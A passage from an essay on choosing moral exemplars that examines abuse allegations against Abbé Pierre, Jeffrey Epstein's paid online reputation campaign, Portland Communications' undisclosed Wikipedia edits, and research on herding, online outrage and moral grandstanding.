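In a closing summary of the first three reports in *Accompagnement du mouvement Emmaüs dans l'accueil de la parole*, De Haas (2025) counted 29 testimonies of sexual touching or forced kissing among the 33. She also had information about at least 24 other people whose accounts she could not check or publish in detail, bringing the total to at least 57. RFI's *Twelve new accusers say French priest Abbé Pierre sexually abused them* (2025) added the twelve people from July 2025 to the 33, for a total of 45. According to Groupe Egaé's *Compte-rendu d'activité de la ligne d'écoute dédiée aux victimes de l'abbé Pierre* (2025), several of the twelve accounts came from relatives or friends. One woman described only a quick kiss on the cheek, which she considered harmless, and came forward to support the others.

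The firm and Emmaus compared the dates and places in each of the 33 testimonies with what they knew of Abbé Pierre's life. This check can show that he was in the right town, but not what he did there. He had been dead for 17 years, and De Haas is clear that her team was listening to witnesses, not running an inquiry in which an accused person answers the evidence.

The resemblance between the accounts is better evidence. Women who helped him walk at youth camps or on visits, decades apart, said he touched their breasts as they did so. Those who came forward after July 2024 could have read the first report, so their accounts are not fully independent of it. But some evidence is much older. A flight attendant made notes about him in the 1960s. A woman who said he had assaulted her at a book signing in 1981 wrote to him about it in 1996 and 2005. A journalist published her own account in the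 magazine *Caretas* in 2007.

### Admissions, and what nobody can now try in court

Abbé Pierre never publicly admitted to assault. In a 2005 book, he wrote that he had sometimes given in to sexual desire despite his vow of chastity, which Coppen rightly describes as an admission of breaking that vow. That admission does not show whether the other person consented.

Two private exchanges come closer. The woman who was 16 or 17 at the time of the first incident told De Haas that she and her father went to see him in 2003, and that she read him a description of what he had done to her. She said he shredded the text but eventually apologised when she asked him to. Another witness remembered the visit and remembered the father saying afterwards that the priest had behaved badly with his daughter, but the apology is known only from the woman's account. In the other exchange, his reply survives.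 He answered the woman from the book signing in March 2005 that he remembered nothing, and asked her to forgive him if he had ever hurt her.

No court has ruled on the accusations. Prosecutors said in February 2025 that they could not open a criminal investigation because the time limits had expired in every case. Emmaus has written to the victims to acknowledge that the violence took place, and the French bishops also treat it as fact, even though both had strong reasons to hope that the accusations were false. Together, the testimonies, the old letters and the notebook make a very strong case that he repeatedly assaulted women. Some individual allegations, especially those that reached the firm second-hand, are much less certain.

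### Who knew

Some bishops knew of serious misconduct towards women within two years of the radio appeal. Archbishop Éric de Moulins-Beaufort, then president of the bishops' conference, wrote in 2024 that at least some of his predecessors were aware of it by 1955–1957. They took measures that included psychiatric treatment. *French bishops urge the Vatican, broader society to help investigate Abbé Pierre* quotes the archbishop as saying that these were kept "very confidential".

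The journalists Laetitia Cherel and Marie-France Etchegoin found that the Vatican knew too. According to *Book claims Vatican knew French charity icon accused of abuse from 1950s*, they read a letter in its archives in which a priest told the Holy See in October 1955 that Abbé Pierre had done "immoral things" on a visit to the United States. They report that the Vatican asked the bishop of Versailles to start a judicial procedure, but nobody did. When their book came out in April 2025, the Conférence des évêques de France (2025) said someone would also have to explain how the Church had forgotten this, and how the files had possibly disappeared from its national archive from 1970 onwards.

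People inside Emmaus knew as well. An employee told De Haas that she had complained to the movement's leaders in 1992, and that they answered that they thought he had calmed down. A woman working on a documentary said that she had alerted the heads of an Emmaus community in 1995 and that they showed no reaction. Another former employee recalled an instruction that women should not go to see him alone. *French church knew of sexual abuse by late priest Abbé Pierre* (2024) reports that Moulins-Beaufort said in September 2024 that Abbé Pierre was adored in the 1990s and that nobody had made allegations then. That may be true of complaints to the bishops, but if the first two women are right, Emmaus received complaints in 1992 and 1995.

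Axelle Brodiez-Dolino and Bruno Dumons drew on archives of the Vatican, the French Church, Emmaus and the police intelligence service for the first study of the case by historians, a book published in October 2026. CNRS's *L'abbé Pierre, au creux des archives*, an announcement from the French national research centre where both work, stresses that the Church and Emmaus took the matter very seriously and tried to have him treated by the methods of the time. CNRS's *J'ai un très grand secret à vous dire* adds that institutions sometimes protected him and never managed to stop him. They therefore seem to have failed less by ignoring the problem than by managing it in secret. Because his treatment was not made public, he could still meet people who did not know they needed to be careful.

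A separate commission is studying what people knew and what enabled his behaviour. Emmaus UK (2024) expected it to start in February 2025 and work for two years. A compensation scheme now in force pays up to 60,000 euros. Bluewin's *Voilà la réparation à laquelle les victimes pourront prétendre* (2026) explains that the amount depends partly on whether the institutions concerned failed to respond.

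### How fame helped to hide the conduct

Some of the allegations date from before Abbé Pierre was famous, so fame cannot explain everything. One dates from 1951. Another woman said that he assaulted her on a train in 1953, when she was 17, and that the nuns who met her off the train told her she had imagined it. He was not yet a national hero, so his being a priest was presumably enough for them to dismiss her account.

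Later, however, his reputation brought people to him. In the early 1990s, a young woman who needed somewhere to live wrote to him because he was known for helping with housing. He put her up for a few days, and she said that he assaulted her at each of about ten meetings. Families who admired him invited him to stay, and organisers chose young volunteers to walk beside him. Other encounters had little to do with his fame. He met nurses, for example, as any elderly man in hospital would.

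The evidence that admiration discouraged complaints is more direct. One victim, a minor at the time, told De Haas that Abbé Pierre had warned her that he was very powerful, that people loved him and that nobody would believe her. A hotel employee, then aged 17 or 18, said that when she reported him in the 1990s, the management told her he was a VIP guest and she must go back to him if he wished. She resigned. A student nurse said her supervisors told her he often behaved that way.

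The most telling account comes from a woman who said that several adults, including Abbé Pierre, had abused her as a child in the 1970s. She had already received compensation from a Church body for abuse by other clergy. According to Groupe Egaé, she did not mention him in that claim because she thought nobody would believe her. This is only one case, but it is hard to explain by general distrust of the Church or shame about abuse, since she had reported less famous clergy to the same institution.

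It is harder to establish whether fame also kept the institutions silent. They had a motive, because his name was on the foundation and his image attracted volunteers and donors to work that mattered to many poor people. A director could have persuaded himself that staying silent to protect that work was kinder. But the Church also kept quiet about priests who were unknown outside their parishes, so it did not keep secrets only for famous men. The bishops did acknowledge in January 2025 that he used "his media aura and the social work he had built up" to commit abuse, as Rivallain (2025) translates their statement in *Abbé Pierre*.

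His authority could also protect other men. In 1967 he wrote to a man accused of misconduct with two underage girls, advising him how to blame his behaviour on poor nervous health, and then recommended him to a doctor. The helpline also received an allegation that he once intervened to stop a police inquiry into the abuse of a minor by the head of a community.

Jean Vanier, Zagzebski's example of a saint, used his reputation for holiness more intimately. L'Arche's 2020 inquiry found that he had usually initiated sexual relations with women while acting as their spiritual guide. Vatican News' *Emmaus founder Abbé Pierre accused of sexual assault* (2024) notes that he perverted Catholic teaching about Jesus and Mary to justify this. A 2023 report for L'Arche identified at least 25 women who had experienced a sexual act or an intimate gesture from him between 1952 and 2019. A woman who doubted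 what was happening had to set her own judgment against that of a man many people considered a living saint.

### Why these cases give no rate of wrongdoing

We hear about these two cases because the men were famous, so they cannot show that admired people are especially likely to be wicked. Suppose that one person in a hundred commits a grave wrong, whether famous or not. Among 1,000 famous people, about 10 will be wrongdoers, and among a million obscure people, about 10,000. If the national press eventually covers 5 of the 10 and 50 of the 10,000, a famous wrongdoer is a hundred times as likely to make the news as an obscure one, although the two groups behave equally badly.

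The number of known victims has a similar problem. CNRS contrasts Abbé Pierre's case with an earlier estimate of 2.8 victims per abusive priest in France, ranging from 1 to 30, and puts him in a category of his own. He may well belong there, but De Haas notes that most testimonies arrived after her reports or press articles appeared, and no ordinary parish priest has had a national helpline devoted to him. Fame probably suppressed complaints while he was alive and increased them after the first report, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

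Estimating a rate requires a sample that was not chosen because of a scandal. The independent commission on abuse in the French Church used a survey of the general population, and told the Assemblée nationale that clergy had abused an estimated 216,000 people, give or take 50,000. That was 0.82 per cent of the people who had spent time in Church settings. But this is an estimate of victims, not offenders, and nobody seems to have tried to produce a comparable one for widely admired people.

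The two cases show that a list of exemplars can contain a serious error for decades. Almost anyone who drew up such a list for France between 1954 and 2023 would have been tempted to include Abbé Pierre, and waiting until after his death would not have helped. The cases also show why a clean record means less when a person is famous. Silence about a man is reassuring if four in five victims would speak up, but it provides very little reassurance if his fame means that only one in five would. A careful compiler would therefore date the list, have a way to remove names, and talk to people who had worked for a candidate and no longer depended on him.

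### Honouring the man and learning from the work

The philosophers Alfred Archer and Benjamin Matheson have examined how to treat people who achieve something great and also do grave wrong. In *When Artists Fall* (2019), they argue that honouring an artist presents him as someone others ought to admire. This can condone the wrong he did, by putting his achievements ahead of his victims and by holding him up as an example. It can also give him more credibility than he deserves, so that people are less inclined to believe his accusers, who may then give up trying to speak. The woman who left Abbé Pierre out of her claim had independently reached much the same conclusion about his honours.

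Archer and Matheson do not think these reasons are always decisive. In a later book, *Honouring and Admiring the Immoral*, they reject any single rule and weigh the reasons on both sides in each case. An achievement can still deserve admiration when the person behind it no longer deserves a statue, and refusing to mention him can hide the contribution of everyone who worked with him.

Emmaus has largely followed this division. It has permanently closed the memorial site dedicated to its founder in Normandy, and the Abbé Pierre Foundation has become the Foundation for the Housing of the Disadvantaged, but both organisations continue their work. A campaigner can still study the appeal of 1954, because its effectiveness did not depend on his being a good man. That reasoning does not extend to copying his character or his way of working. His work is also harder to separate from his conduct than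 a film director's would be, because some of the women he is accused of assaulting met him through the charity. Anyone who adopts Emmaus's methods for housing people should also make sure that a revered founder does not see applicants alone.

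## Paid reputations in the cases of Jeffrey Epstein and Portland Communications

The American financier Jeffrey Epstein tried to buy a good reputation after a criminal conviction, whereas Abbé Pierre's rested largely on work he had done. The emails in which Epstein and his helpers planned this are now public. In 2008 he pleaded guilty in Florida to soliciting prostitution and to procuring a person under 18 for prostitution. He served 13 months in jail, where he was allowed to leave for up to 12 hours a day to work at his office, and then had to register as a sex offender. Federal authorities arrested him again in July 2019 on sex-trafficking charges, and he died in custody that August.

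The emails came out in two batches. A committee of the US House of Representatives published about 20,000 records from Epstein's estate in November 2025, and the Department of Justice released some 3.5 million files in January 2026. Hsu and Bensinger (2026), in *Inside Jeffrey Epstein’s push to cleanse his past online*, reconstructed much of the campaign from the second batch for The New York Times. The campaign targeted search results, magazine articles and a Wikipedia entry, which are the sources someone would check if they were compiling a list of good people in a hurry.

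### Filling the first page of search results

In September 2010 Al Seckel, a self-professed expert on optical illusions, emailed Epstein to ask if he wanted the bad Google results for his name to disappear. Epstein answered "Yes" within two hours. Seckel was the partner of a sister of Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's longtime associate. Seckel reported finding more than 75 pages of derogatory results and no good reference that Epstein could point people to.

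Neither man could delete newspaper reports about the conviction, so Seckel planned to push them off the first page of Google results by filling it with other material. That page has room for only about ten links, and most people never look at the next one.

The team built several websites about Epstein's interest in science and philanthropy, and opened accounts for him on LinkedIn, Pinterest, Vimeo and similar services. Search engines tend to rank a page higher if other sites link to it and lower if its text is copied, so each site needed its own links and wording. Seckel wrote that writers in the Philippines reworked the copy hundreds of times.

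The team also promoted other people called Jeffrey Epstein, including a former chief financial officer of Oracle and a hair transplant doctor, and built a sports website for a Jeffrey Epstein who did not exist. These pages took up places in search results that reports about the financier's crimes would otherwise have held, without praising him. Google also suggested words such as "jail" and "pedophile" to anyone typing his name, and the team tried to change these suggestions.

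In a December 2011 email, Christina Galbraith, who became Epstein's publicist, advised adding a longer list of scientists to his online biography so that search engines would associate him with people who already had good reputations. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, reproduces the email. Epstein had given money to scientists, so the association was real, but Galbraith valued it for its effect on search algorithms.

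In mid-December 2010 Seckel told Epstein that only one negative article remained on the first page. According to The Verge's *How Jeffrey Epstein used SEO to bury news about his crimes*, it was in The Huffington Post, and Seckel found it extremely hard to move because millions of links pointed to the site, which also published new material every day. His progress reports need some caution because, although he said he was keeping none of the money himself, he was also asking Epstein to fund his educational nonprofit and lend him $3.5 million.

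### Articles that looked independent

An article in a well-known publication ranks highly in search results from the start, unlike a new website, which few other sites link to. Epstein's team used several publications that at the time let outside contributors post articles with little editing.

In 2013 Forbes published an article that called Jeffrey Epstein "one of the largest backers of cutting-edge science around the world" and left out his conviction. It appeared under the name of a contributor, Drew Hendricks, who had not written it. According to the Times's account, quoted in *Forbes removes article about Jeffrey Epstein* (Roush, 2019), a public relations firm supplied the text, and Hendricks said he received $600 for posting it under his byline. He also said he had known nothing of Epstein's history and took him for "a guy doing a science thing". National Review ran a piece by Galbraith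 that year about Epstein's gifts to Harvard, and HuffPost ran an article about him in 2017. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money reproduces the Times's description of all three articles.

All three publications took the articles down in July 2019, after the Times asked about them. The Forbes article had been online for about six years by then. Forbes' *How Jeffrey Epstein Manipulated Google Search To Bury His Past* (2026) explains that Tyler Shears, a search specialist whom Epstein hired in 2013, placed such stories and then pushed them up the search rankings, which moved the negative coverage down.

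Epstein got some help without paying for it, just by having his foundation ask politely. Tani (2026), in *New emails show how Epstein used the media to rehab his reputation*, describes an email from the foundation asking Business Insider to remove or swap his police photograph. The foundation said that old negative press was undermining its support for medical research. The managing editor replaced the picture, and when it still turned up in searches, she spoke to the site's technical staff about removing it. Business Insider points out that it has published hundreds of stories about Epstein, several of them with the photograph, so the favour did little to limit its coverage.

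Besides appearing in the rankings, the articles could be cited on Wikipedia, where editors expect contested statements to have a published source. *Epstein's obsessions*, by Smallbones, quotes an early email in which one of Epstein's correspondents warned that the only way to get good material into his entry was to have "some positive things in the mainstream press" to cite. Citing a paid article could make a flattering sentence look properly sourced.

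### The fight over his Wikipedia entry

Epstein's Wikipedia entry mattered more than any single article because it usually came first in a search for his name. In the autumn of 2010, it mentioned his crimes in its opening section and included his police photograph. By November, Seckel reported replacing the photograph with a flattering one captioned "American financier and philanthropist", removing links to graphic accounts of the crimes and adding long passages about philanthropy.

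One account that began editing that October also removed the entry from the category "American sex offenders" and changed the word "girls" to "escorts", which recast children as adults selling a service. Seckel boasted that the team had "hacked" the site to change the photograph. The Signpost (2026) questioned a newspaper's decision to repeat the word "hacked", and anyone can change a picture on Wikipedia without hacking. But Hsu and Bensinger report that the team tried to disrupt administrators' accounts.

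Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, and any editor can follow a page and undo changes to it. Seckel counted 27 editors watching Epstein's entry and reversing his team's changes, often within 15 minutes, so the deleted material kept coming back. Mike Keesling, a search specialist on the team, called the work "an ongoing effort and battle".

A volunteer, Smallbones, used the same public history to reconstruct the later stages years before the emails came out. The title of Smallbones's *I have been asked by Jeffrey Epstein …* comes from a comment that an account named Stgeorge12 left in December 2011 while deleting mention of Epstein's conviction. Stgeorge12 explained that Epstein had asked for a biography without scandals. Wikipedia indefinitely blocked Stgeorge12 and a second account, Ottotiv, on 7 January 2012.

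Six weeks later a user called Turvill appeared. Turvill soon joined discussions about deleting the entry on Epstein, and protested when editors proposed deleting a new entry about a plastic surgeon of the same name. An editor removed the surgeon's page for being an advertisement four hours after it went up. Smallbones suspects that Turvill wanted to replace the original Epstein entry with the surgeon's.

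Turvill then tried a less conspicuous approach, taking over the draft of a separate article about Epstein's foundation, which Wikipedia accepted in August 2013. The article claimed that the foundation funded projects worth $200 million a year. Its financial statements showed less than $20 million over 18 years, or at most about $1.1 million a year. A 100-word biography of Epstein left out his conviction. Turvill's last edit, in January 2015, removed the words "convicted paedophile" from the page. Wikipedia did not block the account until November 2019, after the Times had linked it to Epstein.

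The direct attempt to change a page with 27 watchers failed within minutes. A false figure on the foundation's page, which drew less attention, got past the volunteers who reviewed new articles. Editors could have corrected that page too, if they had noticed the error. Wikipedia could also have protected the main entry better. Commenting on Smallbones's study in March 2020, a Wikipedia administrator noted that nobody had ever restricted editing of the entry to experienced editors, despite years of suspicious changes.

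Smallbones acknowledges that edit histories also don't show who was behind an account, only what it did, and that somebody might impersonate an editor to embarrass Epstein. In this case the evidence came from outside Wikipedia. The annual statement Epstein had to file as a registered sex offender listed "Turville" under the heading "Wikipedia".

### What he paid

The released records give prices for parts of the work.

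| Who | Work | Recorded amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Keesling (from 2010) | Search optimisation with Seckel | At least $22,500, entered in the accounts as "gifts" |
| Integrity Defenders (February 2012) | "Advanced package" to displace bad press | $2,499 |
| Reputation Changer (later in 2012) | One-month trial | $12,500 |
| Tyler Shears (from July 2013) | Search results, articles, Wikipedia | Nearly $51,000 billed in seven months |
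| Drew Hendricks (2013) | Byline on the Forbes article | $600, by his own account |

These sums come to about $89,000. The true total must be higher, because they exclude Galbraith's pay and anything paid toward the $20,000 that Seckel requested for a "hacking" team. Even so, the search consultant Rand Fishkin told The Verge that the prices looked "insanely low". He would have expected an initial fee of $100,000 and a five-figure monthly fee, for a total of at least $700,000 over five years.

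Epstein thought he was paying too much. He complained to Seckel within weeks that "we have failed big time", and in March 2012 he found his results worse than the month before, despite the advanced package. In 2014 he told Shears that they were "still very bad". His accountant wondered whether Reputation Changer was promoting negative articles itself so that Epstein would keep needing its services. There is no sign that this suspicion was right, but it was reasonable, because a client who hires people to deceive strangers cannot easily tell whether they are also deceiving him.

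### The entry and the gifts to MIT

The best-documented test of the campaign took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which accepted $750,000 from Epstein between 2012 and 2017. MIT commissioned a law firm to investigate, and in *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020) found that $525,000 went to the Media Lab and $225,000 to Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering, though press reports often credit the whole sum to the Media Lab. A softened Wikipedia entry can't explain why Lloyd accepted the money, because he had visited Epstein during Epstein's sentence and in 2012 kept the donor's name from the staff who were to process the gift.

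The Media Lab's director, Joi Ito, met Epstein in February 2013 and asked two staff members to look him up. One replied with a link to the Wikipedia entry and a warning that Epstein, though he seemed "a generous philanthropist", might not be someone the lab should work with. The reply reflected both the description that Epstein's team had worked to insert in the contested entry and his conviction.

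At that time the entry said that at least 40 girls had come forward by 2011, and that police had wanted to charge Epstein with several counts of unlawful sex with minors. It also said that he had passed a lie detector test about whether he knew the girls were under age, and that prosecutors thought the evidence weak. Braceras and colleagues noted that such lines "could be read as undercutting the strength of some of the allegations". Hsu and Bensinger take this to mean that the inquiry named edits to the entry as a possible influence on the decision to accept the money, but in that passage Braceras and colleagues do not say who wrote the lines or that the lines persuaded anybody.

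Ito gave the investigators a different explanation, saying that Epstein's well-connected acquaintances had largely convinced him by vouching for Epstein's character. Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder, told Ito that he would take money from Silvio Berlusconi, "so why not Jeff". Linda Stone, who had introduced Ito to Epstein, advised him to focus on Epstein's gifts to Harvard and to scientists. Ito said he thought Epstein had given Harvard more than $30 million.

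Asking people who know someone is usually a good way to learn about his character, but here it was less reliable than reading an encyclopedia. Ito told the investigators that he had consulted colleagues, technology billionaires and a Harvard law professor, but he listed none of the women who had accused Epstein. An assistant relying only on a web page saw the problem at once and raised it again in June, after the first gift had arrived. Smallbones concludes that the accounts softened the entry just enough for MIT to ignore its warning. That is possible, but the assistant understood the warning, and the people who overruled it had other reasons for doing so.

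Three of MIT's vice presidents also knew about the conviction. They agreed to accept his donations to the lab if the gifts stayed small and unpublicised, so that he could not use them to whitewash his reputation. According to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*, he repeatedly ignored the condition, and in 2014 he publicly took credit for two gifts to MIT that he had not made.

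Outside MIT, the evidence comes mostly from people defending themselves. Leon Botstein, the president of Bard College, which took more than $100,000, told the Times that anyone searching for Epstein in 2012 would have found an "ex-con who had done well on Wall Street". The model Naomi Campbell said through her lawyer that she did not know he was a registered sex offender until 2019. If true, this suggests that the campaign could hide the conviction from a casual acquaintance. Botstein's statement suggests a smaller effect, since he knew Epstein had been in prison and apparently thought the offence was mild. Tani's less charitable explanation, which also fits MIT, is that many powerful people did not care.

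### Portland's smaller edits

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, reported that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had paid for edits made to its clients' Wikipedia entries between 2016 and 2024. Wikipedia allows paid editing if the editor discloses it, and some firms openly propose changes for volunteers to consider. The edits Portland paid for were undisclosed, which broke both Wikipedia's terms and the public relations profession's code.

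Six former employees describe Portland's work for Qatar in TBIJ's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*. Qatar had won the right to host the 2022 football World Cup and was facing criticism over the deaths of migrant construction workers. It asked Portland to edit its Wikipedia entry so that readers would not see the worst material straight away. Wikipedia editing had already embarrassed Portland once, and one former employee said, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught." So the firm hired a middleman, who worked through a network of accounts.

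The edits were mild compared with Turvill's. Some added different caveats to negative press reports, or moved them below more favourable material. Others obscured references to a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. The middleman also worked on pages for one of Libya's rival governments and for a billion-dollar philanthropy project that was failing. In The Elephant's *AGRA exposed for censoring criticism of its Green Revolution* (2026), critics accuse AGRA, an African farming programme whose entry was among those changed, of caring more about its image than about its failures.

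Other Wikipedia editors easily spot a blatant change. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the bureau that small changes make a story credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable" (Citizen Lab, *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires*, 2026).

Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the bureau's questions. Wikipedia's volunteers reversed the changes to AGRA's page after the investigation appeared. When Elon Musk endorsed a post that used the findings to call Wikipedia corrupt, the bureau objected in *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* that it had found the opposite, because paid editors who break the rules have a hard time. That is a fair description of how Wikipedia handles false statements, but Portland mostly bought changes in emphasis and order, and volunteers looking for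 falsehoods may not object when a true paragraph is moved down the page.

More recently, in September 2025, an account similarly removed details of Epstein's friendship with Peter Mandelson, a former British ambassador to Washington, from Mandelson's Wikipedia entry. The bureau reported this to Wikipedia's volunteers, who banned two accounts for undisclosed paid editing. Beutler Ink's *Is time running out for Wikipedia?* adds that the deleted material was then restored. Nothing suggests that Mandelson had any part in the edits. As with Turvill and Portland, the volunteers acted after journalists had investigated.

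### What was cheap and what resisted

Epstein's team made up a philanthropic record for him, while Portland's middleman softened criticism of clients who already had a public record. Made-up claims can be checked, and reporters disproved the claim of $200 million a year by looking at the foundation's accounts. Softening is harder to detect because every remaining sentence may be accurate, and a reader who has never heard of the terrorist-financing case will not notice that it has become hard to find.

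Both campaigns show how little the usual signs of a good reputation can cost. A favourable article in a famous magazine needed $600 and a willing contributor. Epstein could write "philanthropist" under his own photograph, and a high place in the search results was a matter of persistence. A program that counted favourable mentions of Epstein in 2013 would have counted his own staff's work several times over: once on his websites, again in the contributed articles, and again wherever Wikipedia cited them. (Whether text of this kind also changes what AI systems say about a person is a separate question.)

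The guilty plea was much harder to hide. Epstein's team could push a report about it down the page, but they could not alter the court's file, which any journalist or volunteer could consult. Independent reporting was almost as hard to suppress. The emails show that the team worried about the Daily Beast, whose editor and reporter Epstein threatened with legal action. In November 2018 the Miami Herald published detailed stories about his plea deal, which brought far more attention than anything before. According to a Herald report carried by ArcaMax, the lawyer Kathryn Ruemmler then advised him that only a full admission of guilt was worth making, and that legally he could not make one.

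Court records are not a perfect measure of wrongdoing either. Prosecutors took the unusual step of presenting Epstein's case to a grand jury, which returned a single charge, and his eventual sentence was light. Stone told MIT's investigators that Epstein had cited his short sentence as evidence of his innocence. The lenient outcome helped his reputation until reporters asked why it had been lenient.

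Somebody choosing exemplars can usefully ask whether a piece of praise would exist if its subject had not wanted it. The Forbes article would not have existed without that wish, but the police photograph would have. On Wikipedia, the answer is often in the edit history, which shows when a flattering passage was added, what it replaced, and whether the account that added it ever wrote about anything else.

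### Campaigns that nobody has exposed

Neither case shows how often paid reputation work succeeds. Epstein's emails are public because prosecutors collected them, his estate gave some to Congress, and Congress passed a law to release the rest. Former employees revealed Portland's methods after months of persuasion, in an industry where most people sign confidentiality agreements. If a client never faces a criminal case and his consultants keep quiet, the reputation produced by a successful campaign looks to outsiders like any other good reputation.

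Epstein was probably a harder client than most. His crimes were notorious, many reputable firms refused to work for him, and he quarrelled about money with those that did. Someone with a smaller scandal, a larger budget and a Wikipedia entry that nobody monitors would presumably get better results for each dollar. But reputation firms have a strong incentive to exaggerate what they can do, and some clients may be paying for search rankings that would have improved anyway as people stopped reading old news. Estimates put the industry's worth in the billions of dollars, which suggests that many clients believe it works.

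## What social media rewards in displays of goodness

Epstein paid people to push flattering pages up the search results. On social media, a person can become more popular without paying for promotion, because people see how many others have liked or shared a post before deciding whether to do the same. Researchers have tested how much this matters by running the same contest several times and by casting the first vote themselves.

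### Eight charts from the same 48 songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, mostly visitors from a site for teenagers, could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds" and showed participants only the downloads from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the worlds could differ only through chance and through people following earlier participants.

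In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. By that measure, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, success became more unequal and harder to predict. A social media feed that puts popular posts at the top is more like the ordered list than the grid.

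Anyone who saw only one world would have thought its listeners largely agreed about which songs were good. The researchers had to compare the worlds to see that some of this agreement was an accident of who arrived first. Nobody can make that comparison for a real celebrity, because there is only one history.

Something can become popular because people were falsely told it already was. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment in which 12,207 participants saw download counts that researchers had inverted to make unpopular songs look like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole.

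Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a similar test on a working website. Over five months they studied 101,281 comments on a news site that they cannot name but that resembles Reddit, according to MIT News. They gave randomly chosen comments an artificial first vote, which let them separate the effect of early votes from the quality of the comments. An artificial vote in favour made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised the final rating by 25 per cent on average, according to The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. An artificial vote against had no such lasting effect, because users tended to correct it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the outcome as path dependence, which means that a comment's rating depends partly on the order in which votes arrive.

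### From songs to people

These results apply only partly to judgments of people. The participants had never heard of the bands and lost nothing by downloading a dull song. But most people already have opinions about a politician and may care a good deal whether he is honest, so the opinions of others may sway them less. Herding on the news site also varied with the topic and with whether users were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

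The influence could be stronger in another respect, because a listener can check a song's reputation by playing it, but a follower has no comparable way to check whether a stranger is kind. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be much stronger outside their experiment because of marketing and media attention. The finding that users corrected unfair votes is the least likely to transfer. Users of the news site could read the comment and see that it didn't deserve a bad rating, whereas someone who reads an accusation against a stranger usually can't tell whether it is unfair.

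The song experiment could also use independent listeners' judgments as a reasonable measure of which songs people like. Research on character has no comparable measure, because independent voters would still be rating a stranger's reputation.

### Likes and moral outrage

Likes attract more likes, which would matter less if the first ones went to good conduct. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied moral outrage, a kind of moral behaviour that attracts many likes. They counted a tweet as moral outrage if its writer reacted to a perceived wrong with feelings such as anger or disgust and blamed someone or wanted them punished. They trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets, then used it to classify 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's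 confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the others about a passenger who was forcibly removed from an overbooked United Airlines plane.

When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. This estimate allows for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was small, and weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. The researchers argue that it could add up over time, and that the feedback political leaders receive sometimes far more than doubles.

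The researchers could not tell from tweets alone whether likes caused the outrage, so they also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants chose 30 times between "posting" an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and tried to collect as many likes as possible. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants chose them more often as the experiment went on. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. People seem to learn to post whatever their audience rewards, and earlier research had found that audiences on real platforms respond especially strongly to moral and emotional posts. Because participants had an incentive to collect likes, the experiments show that people can learn from likes, but are weaker evidence of how much people care about them in ordinary life.

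Expressions of outrage depend on a user's network as well as on feedback. Users in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own views, and responded less to likes. They may already have learned from their feeds what their friends expected.

Outrage is weak evidence of a writer's own goodness, though it is often justified and can lead people to punish wrongdoers or join a campaign. A furious post about a landlord who evicts a sick tenant takes a minute to write, and it shows what the writer condemns but not how he treats his own tenants. Readers may misjudge even the anger. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that people tend to see more outrage in others' posts than is there, especially if they use social media a lot to learn about politics.

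### Moral talk as a way to gain status

Some people who condemn a landlord want to help the tenant, but others mainly want readers to notice how much they care. *Moral Grandstanding* (Warmke and Tosi, 2016) defines grandstanding as using public discourse for moral self-promotion, and argues that it is typically bad. A grandstander may exaggerate his anger, join in when a crowd is already shaming someone, or make a stronger claim than the last speaker to seem more sensitive to injustice.

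Nobody can identify grandstanding from the words alone. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2019) compares it with lying. If two people make the same false statement, only the one who means to deceive is lying. Likewise, if two people post the same sentence about injustice, only the one who is trying to impress others is grandstanding. A grandstander may also sincerely believe what he posts.

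Grubbs and colleagues asked people about their motives in six studies with almost 6,800 participants. Their questionnaire separates two ways of seeking status, prestige and dominance. Prestige is measured with statements such as "My moral/political beliefs should be inspiring to others." Dominance includes sharing one's beliefs to make opponents feel bad or ashamed. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.0 to 4.6 for prestige and around 2.4 to 2.6 for dominance, so people admitted much more readily to wanting to inspire others than to wanting to shame them.

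People who scored high on dominance also tended to score high on the aggressive and exploitative side of narcissism, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71. People with stronger dominance or prestige motives tended to have more quarrels over politics and morality, including lost friendships and fights on social media. There was no consistent difference between left and right, although in one sample people at both political extremes scored higher on prestige.

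Some people who are not grandstanding may still score high on the prestige questions. A campaigner against child labour presumably hopes that others will come to share her beliefs, so she would agree with several of the statements. The studies also measured what speakers want, not how audiences respond. They support the view that some people use moral talk to seek status, but they do not show that grandstanders end up with more followers than other people.

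### Narcissism and the number of friends

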